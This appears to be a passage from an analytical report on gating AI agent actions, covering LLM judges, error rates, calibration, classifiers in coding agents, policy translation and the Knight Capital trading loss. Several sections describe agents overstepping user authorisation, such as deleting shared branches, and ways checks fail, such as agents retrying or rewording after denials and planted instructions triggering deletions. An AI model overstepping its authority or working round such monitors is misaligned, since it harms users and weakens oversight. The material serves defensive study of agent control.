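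Pérez-Acle illustrates the problem with a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved, states that no such number exists. Opening the safe is forbidden, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Tests of up to a million steps found no violation, but they can't rule out a later one. Running a program will eventually reveal any forbidden action of this kind, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program.

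Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply the same reasoning to an agent's loop in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Their agent runs one program and, if that program halts, runs a second, dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will ever run the dangerous program requires predicting whether the first one halts. They conclude that filters, lists of permitted tools and certificates can offer only imperfect safety.

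An imperfect checker can refuse safe programs or admit dangerous ones. If a firm allows only ten programs that its staff have proved safe, it will refuse many other safe programs, but it won't run a dangerous one. The theorems rule out a checker that is always right and always gives an answer, but they allow one that refuses whatever it can't verify. Pérez-Acle makes a similar point: a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and it can either admit or refuse the rest. Checking a proof is routine for a machine even when finding one is hard, so the agent can also supply a proof of safety with its program, as in the "proof-carrying code" that Schneider describes.

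A developer can also restrict the language, as Soteria does with plans that a proof tool can check. Setting a time limit makes every question about a program's behaviour within that limit decidable, but the answer may still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always correct must run for nearly the whole time limit on some programs. Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is still PSPACE-complete when time and memory are bounded, so it has no known efficient general solution.

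In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs built to defeat the checker rather than from typical ones. This is only partly reassuring for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because a stranger could send it such a program.

The gate can enforce many conditions without predicting what a program will do, by running the program in an environment where every outside effect passes through a check. To exceed the daily cap, for example, a program has to contact the bank, and the gate can block that request without analysing the code that produced it. The cap is a safety property on payments, so the gate can enforce it for any program, including one whose behaviour nobody can predict.

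The environment has to include every agent that could contribute to a violation. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are provably safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might copy salaries into a shared folder and another email the folder's contents to a supplier. If each agent has its own gate and trace, each trace records only one of the two steps, so neither gate can connect them. A gate that checks a shared trace can block the email.

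## What happens when a condition calls for judgement?

Ray's theorem on enforceable policies assumes that every predicate returns the correct answer. No program can guarantee this for the small firm's rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, because whether an email contains personal data depends on what its words mean and what the reader already knows. A program can search an email for phone numbers and card numbers, but "the tenant in the top flat has started chemotherapy" contains neither and still reveals who is ill to anyone who knows the building. A phone number may also belong to a company's reception desk rather than to a person.

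It can be even harder to determine whether an action matches what the user asked for, because the user may not have been specific. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a check on the company's coding agent, mentions a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete the ones that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

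A gate can pass such a condition to a judge. The judge reads the proposed action and some of its context, then scores the action, for example from 0 (clearly compliant) to 100 (clearly a violation). The gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 60, the gate enforces "the score is below 60" exactly, but that is only a stand-in for "the email contains no personal data". The firm has to compare the judge's verdicts with labels from people to find out how good a stand-in it is.

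### Misses and false blocks

A judge's miss rate is the share of violating actions that it lets through. Its false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it stops. If *s* is the score and *θ* the threshold, then

miss rate *β* = P(*s* < *θ* | the action violates the condition)

false-block rate *α* = P(*s* ≥ *θ* | the action complies).

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 1% of which violate a condition, and the judge misses 5% of the violations and wrongly blocks 10% of the other actions.

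| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Compliant actions | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

The judge catches 95 of the 100 violations, but only about one in eleven of the actions it blocks is a violation, because violations are rare. If half of the 10,000 actions were violations, the same judge would correctly block 4,750 actions and wrongly block 500.

Raising the threshold reduces false blocks and increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Plotting the two error rates for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The firm has to choose a point on this curve. For example, the firm might accept many false blocks on emails to strangers, where a leak can't be undone, but few on internal notes.

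Checking the approved list before consulting the judge also reduces false blocks. If 95% of the compliant actions are emails to approved addresses, the judge reviews only the other 495 compliant actions, and false blocks fall from 990 to about 50. The number of misses stays the same, because every violating email goes to an unapproved address and still reaches the judge.

### Why a wrapper can't beat the curve

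The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, identifies the best possible rule for this kind of decision. For each input the judge might receive, one calculates how much more common that input is among violations than among compliant actions. This number is the likelihood ratio. The best rule blocks the inputs with the highest ratios first and continues until the miss rate is low enough. (If the last input would take it past the target, the rule blocks that input only some of the time, at random.)

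For example, suppose one kind of email makes up 20% of violations and 1% of compliant emails, and another makes up 20% of violations and 10% of compliant ones. Blocking either kind catches the same number of violations, but blocking the second causes ten times as many false blocks. So if a rule blocks the second kind and allows the first, swapping them reduces false blocks without missing more violations.

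Ray applies this to gates. For a given miss rate, no "rule, ensemble, or wrapper" can have a lower false-block rate than the best rule using the same information. A wrapper is software around the judge that, for example, runs it three times and takes a vote. The result applies to a single decision and doesn't account for how a block changes what the agent proposes next.

The limit depends on what counts as the information. If it is the text of the email, a real judge may perform far worse than the best rule for that text, so a better model or prompt can still help. If it is one judge's score, a second judge's score adds information. In a small comparison, Ray found that averaging three judges' scores separated violations from compliant requests slightly better than the best single judge did. Ray did not test whether the difference was due to chance.

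Another of Ray's experiments shows that the right information can help a judge a lot, but only if the judge is able to use it. The experiment used 123 pairs of cases in which the tool call and the instruction were identical. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output, such as a web page, in the other. A judge that reads only the call can't tell the two apart. When the judges also received the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest, and one with half a billion gave equal scores in every pair.

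### Misses over repeated attempts

An agent that wants to send a forbidden email can try again after a block. If the judge misses each violation with probability *β*, and its errors on different attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *H* violating attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *β*)ᴴ.

With a 5% miss rate, this is 14% after three attempts, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty.

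The independence assumption can fail in both directions. If the agent resubmits the same email and the judge always gives it the same score, ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. If the agent rewords the email after each denial, the judge may be more likely to miss the later versions. If the miss rate stays at 5% on every attempt, the total probability can't exceed *H* × *β*, or 50% for ten attempts, however the errors are related.

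Most runs contain few violations, so their risk is much lower. If each of 20 steps independently has a 1% chance of being a violation, the probability that a violation gets through is about 1%. The main danger is an agent that keeps trying, which is a reason to limit attempts. Anthropic's coding agent stops and asks a person after three denials in a row or 20 in total.

### Choosing a threshold from examples

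The firm could guess a threshold, but a method called conformal calibration lets it choose one that comes with a guarantee about misses. Ray's version has four steps:

1. Collect *n* actions that violate the condition, and have the judge score each of them.
2. Choose *δ*, the highest acceptable probability that a run contains a violation the gate let through, and *H*, the largest number of steps in a run.
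3. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1) × *δ* / *H*, rounded down to a whole number.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every action that scores at least that much. If *k* is 0, block everything.

Suppose the firm has 99 emails that broke the personal-data rule, wants a 5% limit, and considers one email at a time, so *H* is 1. Then *k* is 100 × 0.05 = 5. If the fifth-lowest score among the 99 is 32, the gate blocks every email that scores 32 or more. A new violating email brings the total to 100 and is equally likely to have any rank among them. It gets through only if its score is one of the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%.

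The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the new violation and the 99 old ones are equally likely to occur in any order. In practice, the old examples must be typical of the violations the gate will face. If the firm collected them from marketing emails and the assistant now handles payroll, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover violations that someone has disguised with text that misleads the judge.

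Even when exchangeability holds, the 5% is an average over all the sets of examples the firm might have collected, so a firm with an unlucky set may get a threshold that misses more than 5%. The guarantee also doesn't limit false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it.

With too few examples, the method can choose that gate. A 5% limit on a single decision requires at least 19 violating examples, because with 18 the calculation in step 3 gives 0.95, which rounds down to 0. For a run of 20 steps with the same overall limit, the firm needs 399 violating examples. Ray shows that calibrating on complete runs avoids dividing by *H*, but the firm then needs complete runs that resemble future ones.

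### Twenty-three judges on the same requests

Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that encounter planted instructions while they work. The judges included open and closed language models and dedicated safety classifiers. Ninety-seven of the instructions were ordinary user requests, and the other 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations.

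A judge's area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that it scores a random violation higher than a random compliant request. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The 23 judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models weren't consistently better. None was significantly better than the reference judge, Gemma 2 9B, which scored 0.813. But with only 132 instructions, the test would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 0.1.

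Ray also repeatedly calibrated each judge on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. With a 5% limit on misses, every judge had to block everything, because the method needs 19 violations and half of the 35 is only 17 or 18. With a 10% limit, Gemma missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant requests. With a 20% limit, Gemma missed 13.8% of violations, but the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%. Testing 23 judges at four limits gave 92 results. The judge blocked everything in 24 of them, and Ray could be statistically confident in only 26 others that the miss rate was within the limit.

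These figures probably understate what a judge can do in a real gate. The judges received only the text of each instruction, without a tool call or any history, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless unless one knows that a stranger wrote them. Judges from seven companies agreed with each other more than with the benchmark's labels. This could mean that the labels don't measure risk, or that the judges make the same mistakes.

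Results also vary a lot between tests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of violations in a small set of tool calls that Ray assembled and 46% of those in AgentDojo. Its false-block rate was about 10% in both. A firm therefore can't rely on a published error rate unless the test resembled its own work.

### Google's rules in plain English

Google sells a gate of this kind, which was in preview in November 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, an administrator writes rules in ordinary English and a language model applies them without translating them into a policy language. The gate intercepts each tool call the agent's model proposes and sends the judging model the call, the user's prompt, the conversation so far, the rules and the list of available tools.

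The judge checks whether a call matches what the user asked for and whether it follows the administrator's rules, and the gate blocks any call that fails either check. For example, if a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the model proposes sending an email, the email fails the first check. The gate replaces a blocked call with a message that explains the reason. Administrators can switch off the check on the user's intent.

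Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example, in which an agent works for a finance team and has tools for finding and opening shared files, emailing people and deleting drafts. The administrator has written a single rule for it: until the company announces its earnings, unreleased quarterly results may go only to example.com addresses. The gate allows an email to the controller, a senior finance employee, and blocks one addressed to an outside investor and copied to a personal Gmail address. In a third case, the agent reads a planning document that contains a hidden instruction to delete drafts from a folder. The gate blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

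Deepti Sehrawat, a Google software engineer quoted by Help Net Security, warns that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. She recommends reviewing them in a dry run before enforcing them. Google's gate also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them, so it doesn't protect agents that use streaming. The judge can use only the information it receives, so Sehrawat advises developers to put facts such as the earnings date in the agent's instructions. If the company then postpones the announcement and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will apply the wrong date.

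Some of Google's examples don't need a language model as a judge. One rule in Google Cloud's overview forbids automatic refunds above $75. An exact predicate can compare two numbers without error, whereas a language model might occasionally get the comparison wrong. Writing the rule in plain English lets staff change it without changing any code, but so would storing the limit in a settings file. Google presents its gate as an addition to conventional access controls.

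### Classifiers in coding agents

Coding agents run commands on a user's computer, and until recently they asked the user to approve most of them. Their developers now offer classifiers that approve or block actions instead, and have published some error rates.

In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project don't need approval. A fast filter reviews most other actions. Those it flags go to a slower stage, in which the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised.

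OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, in which a second agent reviews actions that would leave the coding agent's restricted environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the reviewing agent denied artificial examples of overeager actions and how often it agreed with users who had approved an action.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a much harder, independent test. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk was not.

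| Classifier and test | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast filter only (Anthropic) | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, both stages (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The first two rows show the trade-off between the two errors. If these rates applied to the earlier illustration of 10,000 actions, the filter alone would miss about 7 violations and wrongly block about 840 actions, while both stages together would miss 17 and wrongly block 40. The miss rates are rough because they are based on 52 cases, so a single case changes the rate by about two percentage points. OpenAI's 0.9% counts every denial of a user-approved action, and some of those denials may have been right.

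In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Ji and colleagues deliberately tested this kind of ambiguity, which helps to explain their much higher miss rate. Their 70.3% covers only the 160 actions that the classifier evaluated. Another 93 were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Including them raises the miss rate to 81%. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often made the same change by editing a file.

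The two companies also give their judges different information. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages. Extra information can distract a real judge, even though in theory it can never hurt the best possible rule.

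A classifier doesn't have to be very accurate to catch more dangerous commands than a tired user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session. During the session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, and the comparison doesn't cover how often auto mode blocks safe commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

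### Does a judged condition count as machine-checkable?

In one sense, a machine can still check a condition that calls for judgement. It applies the condition to every action without waiting for a person, and the firm can measure how often it errs. Exact checks can also be wrong, because they depend on records, such as the supplier register, that may contain errors.

However, if the register is wrong, the firm can correct the entry, and the gate will then decide every later payment to that payee correctly. A judge has no such entry to correct, so the firm can only change the prompt or the model and measure the error rates again, and the judge may still miss the next email of the same kind. Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and don't expect systems like it to provide deterministic guarantees.

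A machine can therefore check a judged condition only in a weaker sense. An exact gate with correct facts never allows an inadmissible action, but a gate with a judge will sometimes allow one even when everything works as designed. That risk may be acceptable for an edit the user can undo, but probably not for an email that contains the whole customer list. For that email, the firm needs either a person's approval or a stricter exact rule, such as no attachments to unapproved recipients.

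If an action has to pass both the exact predicates and the judge, the judge can only block more actions, so its mistakes can't let a payment exceed the daily cap. But if the judge can grant exceptions to the cap, a mistaken exception can let through a payment that the cap should have blocked.

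## Can rules in ordinary language be turned into checkable conditions?

A gate can evaluate an exact condition only after someone has written it in a form that software can run, and organisations keep most of their rules in handbooks, contracts and emails. Suppose an online shop lets an agent pay refunds under this rule: "Refunds over $500 need a manager's approval unless the customer is a premium member." A programmer might translate it like this:

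```
allow refund if
    amount <= 500
    or customer is premium
    or a manager has approved
```

The structure is right, but each line hides a decision that the sentence leaves open.

### One sentence, sixteen rules

| Words in the rule | What they leave open | A case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunds" | Each refund, or all refunds on one order? | Two refunds of $300 on the same order |
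| "$500" | Which day's exchange rate applies to other currencies? | €460, worth $506 on the day of purchase and $495 today |
| "a manager's approval" | Approval of this exact amount, or of any refund to this customer? | A manager approved $550 and the agent proposes $900 |
| "is a premium member" | On the day of purchase, or on the day of the refund? | The customer's membership lapsed last week |

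The word "over" is clear. A refund of exactly $500 isn't over $500, so a programmer who writes "amount < 500" has made a mistake. But the text leaves open the four questions in the table. With two possible answers to each, there are 16 different rules, and only the shop can choose between them.

Suppose the shop counts all refunds on an order, converts them at the rate on the day of purchase, wants approval of the exact amount, and goes by membership on the day of purchase. The condition is then

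*r* + *v* ≤ 500 ∨ *M*(*c*, *d*) ∨ *A*(*o*, *v*),

where *v* is the new refund in dollars and *r* is the total of earlier refunds on order *o*. *M*(*c*, *d*) is true if customer *c* was a premium member on the purchase date *d*, and *A*(*o*, *v*) is true if a manager has approved the amount *v* for that order.

The shop also needs records that show whether each part of the rule holds. If its database stores only current memberships, no program can evaluate *M*(*c*, *d*) for last March, and a programmer who checks today's status instead changes the policy without saying so. The shop must start keeping a membership history or choose a different rule.

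### Valid syntax and correct meaning

A translation is syntactically correct if it follows the grammar of the formal language, so that software can read it. It is semantically correct if it gives the same answer as the intended rule in every case. Consider this attempt at the refund rule:

```
block refund if
    amount > 500
    and customer is premium
    and no manager has approved
```

This program runs without an error, but it has the exception backwards. It demands approval for premium members and pays everyone else any amount.

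In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the two kinds of correctness. They gave language models English descriptions of planning problems to translate into PDDL, the standard language for such problems, whose basic form follows STRIPS. The models received the predicates and actions and had to write the starting state and the goal. In one set of problems, a robot moves balls between rooms. If the description asks for two balls in room 1 and the translation mentions only one, the translation is still valid and a planner can solve it, but the robot may leave the other ball where it was.

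Many different files can describe the same problem, so comparing their text would reject correct answers. Zuo and colleagues' software instead turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the two graphs match apart from the objects' names. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct by this test. Their best model trained specially for the task reached 34.2%.

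These results are for 2024 models, and part of the gap came from a technical slip in which the models often declared object types in two domains that have none. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this slip. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless rely on the same two figures when they call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. They give seven of their review's nine main claims the lowest certainty grade, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

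### What newer models achieve

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems, giving each model up to three attempts. After each attempt, software checked the syntax, ran a planner and used a language-model critic to judge whether the translation matched the description, then reported any faults to the model. The researchers also tried 60 problems that involve time or quantities, but for these they could check only whether the result had the same structure as a reference file. The ranges cover prompts with and without a worked example.

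| Model | Planetarium, passed the automatic checks | Planetarium, correct meaning | Time and quantities, passed the automatic checks | Time and quantities, matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50–58% | 27–42% | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98–100% | 93–98% | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The best 2026 model made no mistakes on the kind of problem that GPT-4o got wrong three times out of four. The low figures in the last column are harder to interpret, because a translation can differ from the reference and still be right. They don't show that the models misunderstood the problems, but nobody has established that the models understood them. This matters for the refund rule, which involves both a quantity and a date.

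The critic was a weak substitute for a reference. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the translations by hand and found that the critic, in this case GPT-4.1-mini, had judged 13 correctly. Its errors included accepting three that misrepresented the task. The descriptions were also fairly formal, and the models received a ready-made vocabulary, whereas someone translating a handbook has to decide what "premium" refers to in the database.

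Goals that people write in their own words are a better test. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planning software to test video games. People who had never used PDDL wrote more than half of them. Six models from 2025 each translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, with one syntax error in all 540 answers.

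Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available predicates and objects, and the right answer was to report this. In 18 answers, a model wrote a formula anyway. This happened much more often with an early version of the prompt, before the researchers added examples of why a goal might be inexpressible. The main risk for the shop without a membership history is that a model makes the same error and writes a tidy condition using whatever membership field it can find.

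High accuracy on single sentences doesn't guarantee a correct translation of a whole policy. If a translator gets each rule right 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 20% chance of translating a 40-rule policy without a mistake.

### False assurance

A gate can ensure that every run complies with the formula, and a proof can show that it does so. This guarantees compliance with the rule the shop meant only if every run that complies with the formula also complies with that rule.

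If the formula is stricter than the rule, the gate blocks some legitimate refunds and customers complain. A looser formula lets through refunds that needed approval and records them as having passed the check, and the recipients have no reason to report them. Adding a second gate, a plan verifier or an audit program doesn't help if they all use the same formula, because they will approve the same payments. The formula also makes the same error every time that kind of case comes up, whereas a language-model judge might catch some of those cases.

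*LEANGUARD* checks tool calls against a policy written in the language Lean, and includes a proof that the checking procedure matches a formal definition of what such policies mean. In a test with five Qwen models, agents without the guard made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and agents with it made none. Both the proof and the count take the Lean policy as given, so if that policy had the refund exception backwards, the guarded agents would still show zero violations.

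### Finding the rules that apply to a tool

To turn a policy document into checkable conditions, someone has to find the sentences that govern each tool and then translate them. IBM's ToolGuards automates both steps. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, tested it on the policy of a simulated airline whose agent has 14 tools. A language model first lists the passages that apply to each tool, such as the conditions for cancelling a reservation. It also writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that break it.

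The researchers compared these lists with their own. Of the passages GPT-4o selected, 88% were relevant, but it found only 77% of those it should have found. When the researchers added unrelated rules from a retailer to the document, a score combining both measures fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Missing passages matter most because a rule left off the list is never turned into code. Zwerdling and colleagues point out that an expert can delete an irrelevant passage more easily than notice an absent one.

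The software then turns the examples into tests, and a model writes guard code for each tool, runs the tests and revises the code until they pass or it runs out of attempts. To check the code, the researchers wrote 61 tests of their own for the six tools that change something. GPT-4.1's code passed an average of 82% of these tests per tool (ranging from 54% to 100%) when written from the human-made lists, and 75% when written from the generated lists. The code failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones, because some guards crashed and a crash counted as a block.

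A failure rate of 18% to 25% is too high for a check that lets refunds go out without further review, although the models are from 2024 and 2025. IBM's design lets an expert step in after the passages are listed and again after the code is written. In Langflow (2026), a tool for building agents that now includes ToolGuards, users generate the code in one mode, then review and approve it before switching to the mode that enforces it.

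### Computing what the agent still has to do

Many rules require an extra action instead of forbidding one. For example, a car maker's policy might require an in-car assistant to "close all windows if they are open more than 20%" when it turns on the air conditioning. Blocking the air conditioning would not carry out this rule, since the driver asked for it to be turned on.

Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built an in-car assistant that works out the missing actions. At the start of a conversation, a language model compiles the written policy into rules of seven types, including preconditions, prohibitions and automatic actions. Where it can, it also gives a rule an executable form with five parts. In the paper's example, the air-conditioning rule, the parts are the tool that reads the window positions, the fields to check,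 the comparison "greater than", the threshold 20, and the action "close this window".

Suppose the windows are open 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, and the assistant's draft only turns on the air conditioning. Ordinary code takes the last reading of the windows and applies the draft's own actions to it, which gives a projected state *ŝ*. It then calculates

owed = required(*ŝ*) \ (done ∪ proposed),

meaning the actions that the rules require in that state, minus those the assistant has already taken or included in the draft. Here the assistant owes two actions, closing the driver's window and the passenger's. The software sends the draft back with both calls written out. Once the assistant adds them, all four projected positions are at most 10%, nothing is owed, and the draft can go ahead. Had the draft also opened every window to 50%, the projection would have revealed a violation that didn't exist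 yet.

Even this rule, "Close all windows if they are open more than 20%", has two readings. Bouchekir and colleagues' version closes each window that is open more than 20%, so the one at 10% stays open. The rule could also mean that all the windows should close if any one of them is open more than 20%. The calculation is equally exact under either reading.

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the underlying model, the assistant succeeded in all three tries on 16 of 30 hidden tasks from a competition, compared with 15 for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded at least once on 24 tasks, compared with 20 for the baseline. The assistant did best on tasks that tested whether it would admit that something was unavailable, where code can look up the answer, and worst on ambiguous requests, where it had to judge whether to ask the driver a question. It used 362,000 tokens (units of text) per try and took 19.2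 seconds per turn, compared with 82,000 tokens and 3.2 seconds for the baseline.

The system also fails open. It can't check anything for which it has no compiled rule, and a check that crashes counts as a pass. If the compiler can't match a required action to a real tool call, the rule becomes advisory. Revisions are also capped, and according to the published algorithm, the draft goes out after the final revision without another check. Failing open may be tolerable for car windows, but a shop would want the system to block a refund it hadn't checked.

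### Questions, tests and proofs

Google's *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) combines most of the known remedies for mistranslation. A model reads a safety request in English and writes a function that allows or denies an action, along with formal constraints that the function must satisfy. The system then asks the user about ambiguities, generates tests, and uses a program verifier called Nagini to prove a Hoare triple, with the function as the program and the constraints as its precondition and postcondition. If the proof fails, the model uses the resulting error to correct its work.

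For the refund rule, a good question would be whether membership counts on the day of purchase or the day of the refund. But a model can generate questions only about ambiguities it detects. If it interprets "refund" as each separate payment, it won't generate a question about whether two payments of $300 should be added together. When no user is available, VeriGuard fills in the answers itself by guessing the most plausible interpretation.

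Tests can expose a wrong guess if they include the right cases. All 16 versions of the rule pass three obvious tests: a $200 refund without approval, a $700 refund to an ordinary customer without approval, and a $700 refund to a premium member. The versions differ only in awkward cases, such as a lapsed membership or a second refund on the same order. Tests that a model derives from its own misreading are even less useful, since the code and the tests will agree. *NOMOS* (2026) similarly criticizes ToolGuards, whose assurance extends only as far as its generated tests. *NOMOS* compiles policies into data instead of code, checks that data against the tools' descriptions, and replays existing transcripts to see how the rules would have applied.

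A proof covers every possible input, including amounts nobody thought to test. It shows that the function satisfies the constraints, but the same kind of model wrote both the function and the constraints from the same sentence. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's value depends on a user checking that the constraints express what was meant.

The function's inputs are another weak point, because a language model extracts them from the agent's text while the agent is running. In an example from VeriGuard's own prompt, the text identifies one email recipient only as "Dona Jhonson", but the expected extraction is dona@example.com, an address that does not appear in the text. Even a function proven correct would then approve or reject an address that a model had made up. In the shop, the model could similarly extract "I'm a premium member" from a customer's message and record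 the membership as a fact.

VeriGuard did well in tests, but the results give little evidence of what the proof contributes. In a benchmark of attacks on agents, 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model, and none succeeded with either VeriGuard or a plain language-model judge. Agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard than with the judge, by 12.5 to 23.1 percentage points. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the first generated policy cut the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate had reached zero before they added the proof.

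### Review by the owner of the policy

Only someone with authority over the refund policy can decide what it should mean. That person may be a finance manager who doesn't read Python or formal logic, and a model's English explanation of the code is another translation that could be wrong.

Concrete cases are easier to judge. If two versions of a rule differ in meaning, they decide at least one case differently, and software can search for that case when the conditions are as simple as these. The manager can then answer a question such as "A customer bought a $600 coat as a premium member and has since cancelled the membership. Does the refund need approval?" Four such questions are enough to choose among the 16 versions, but they can't reveal a version that neither the programmer nor the model considered, such as one that bars managers from approving their own refunds.

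The manager's approval applies to one translation, so the shop should store that version and enforce only it. If the shop changes one sentence and has a model translate the whole policy again, the model may translate the unchanged sentences differently, and the manager would have to review those too.

The shop can also rewrite the sentence. Langflow advises users to write each policy as a single, specific rule that software can check from the tool's arguments or from stored data. Its example, "Only Gold customers are eligible for a 10% discount on all doctor appointments", still doesn't settle whether a Silver customer may have 5%. For refunds, the shop could write: "If refunds on one order would total more than 500 US dollars at the purchase day's exchange rate, a manager must first approve the exact amount, unless the customer was a premium member on the day of purchase." This is clumsier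 than the original, but the staff and the gate would then apply the same rule. Rewriting works only for rules that somebody has already written down.

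## Why is it hard to state the conditions for an open-ended task?

For some kinds of action, such as stock trading in the United States, people have already written down most of the conditions that matter, and machines check them many times a second. An open-ended task lacks a comparable set of written conditions that a machine can check.

### Checks on stock orders

In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The rule requires these brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, exceed limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The controls must also block orders for securities that a customer may not trade and restrict the trading systems to people the broker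 has approved.

Suppose a customer wants to buy *q* shares at price *p*. A broker might check three conditions:

- *E* + *q* × *p* ≤ *L*
- *q* ≤ *Q*
- |*p* − *m*| ≤ 0.05 × *m*

*E* is the value of the customer's existing positions and open orders, *L* is the customer's limit, *Q* is the largest order the broker accepts, and *m* is the market price. This broker chose the 5%, because the rule doesn't set any numbers.

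The checks have to come before the trade because errors grow quickly. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the SEC considers a program that malfunctions while placing 1,000 orders a second. If nobody notices for two minutes and the average order is 300 shares at $20, the program places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange and relied on the customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

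### The Knight Capital loss

On 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers had to begin complying with the rule, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software error. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC order, describes what happened. Knight's router, the program that sent orders to exchanges, split each customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped sending them once the customer's order was filled. But the router still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that made this code stop, and never retested the code. In July 2012, a technician failed to copy an update to one of the router's eight servers. A setting that activated a new feature on the other seven then activated the old code on the eighth.

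The router turned 212 customer orders into trades of more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this activated the old code there too.

Knight could have prevented most of the loss with a simple condition that the router may not buy or sell more shares than a customer ordered. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to the router. Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router, so they couldn't catch orders that the router itself created. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. Knight paid a $12 million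 penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight's conditions would have been easy to state, although Knight failed to enforce them. An order has only a few parts, such as the security, the quantity, the price and whether to buy or sell. The harm can be measured in shares and dollars. It is also clear who is responsible for each limit, because the broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and its chief executive must certify them every year.

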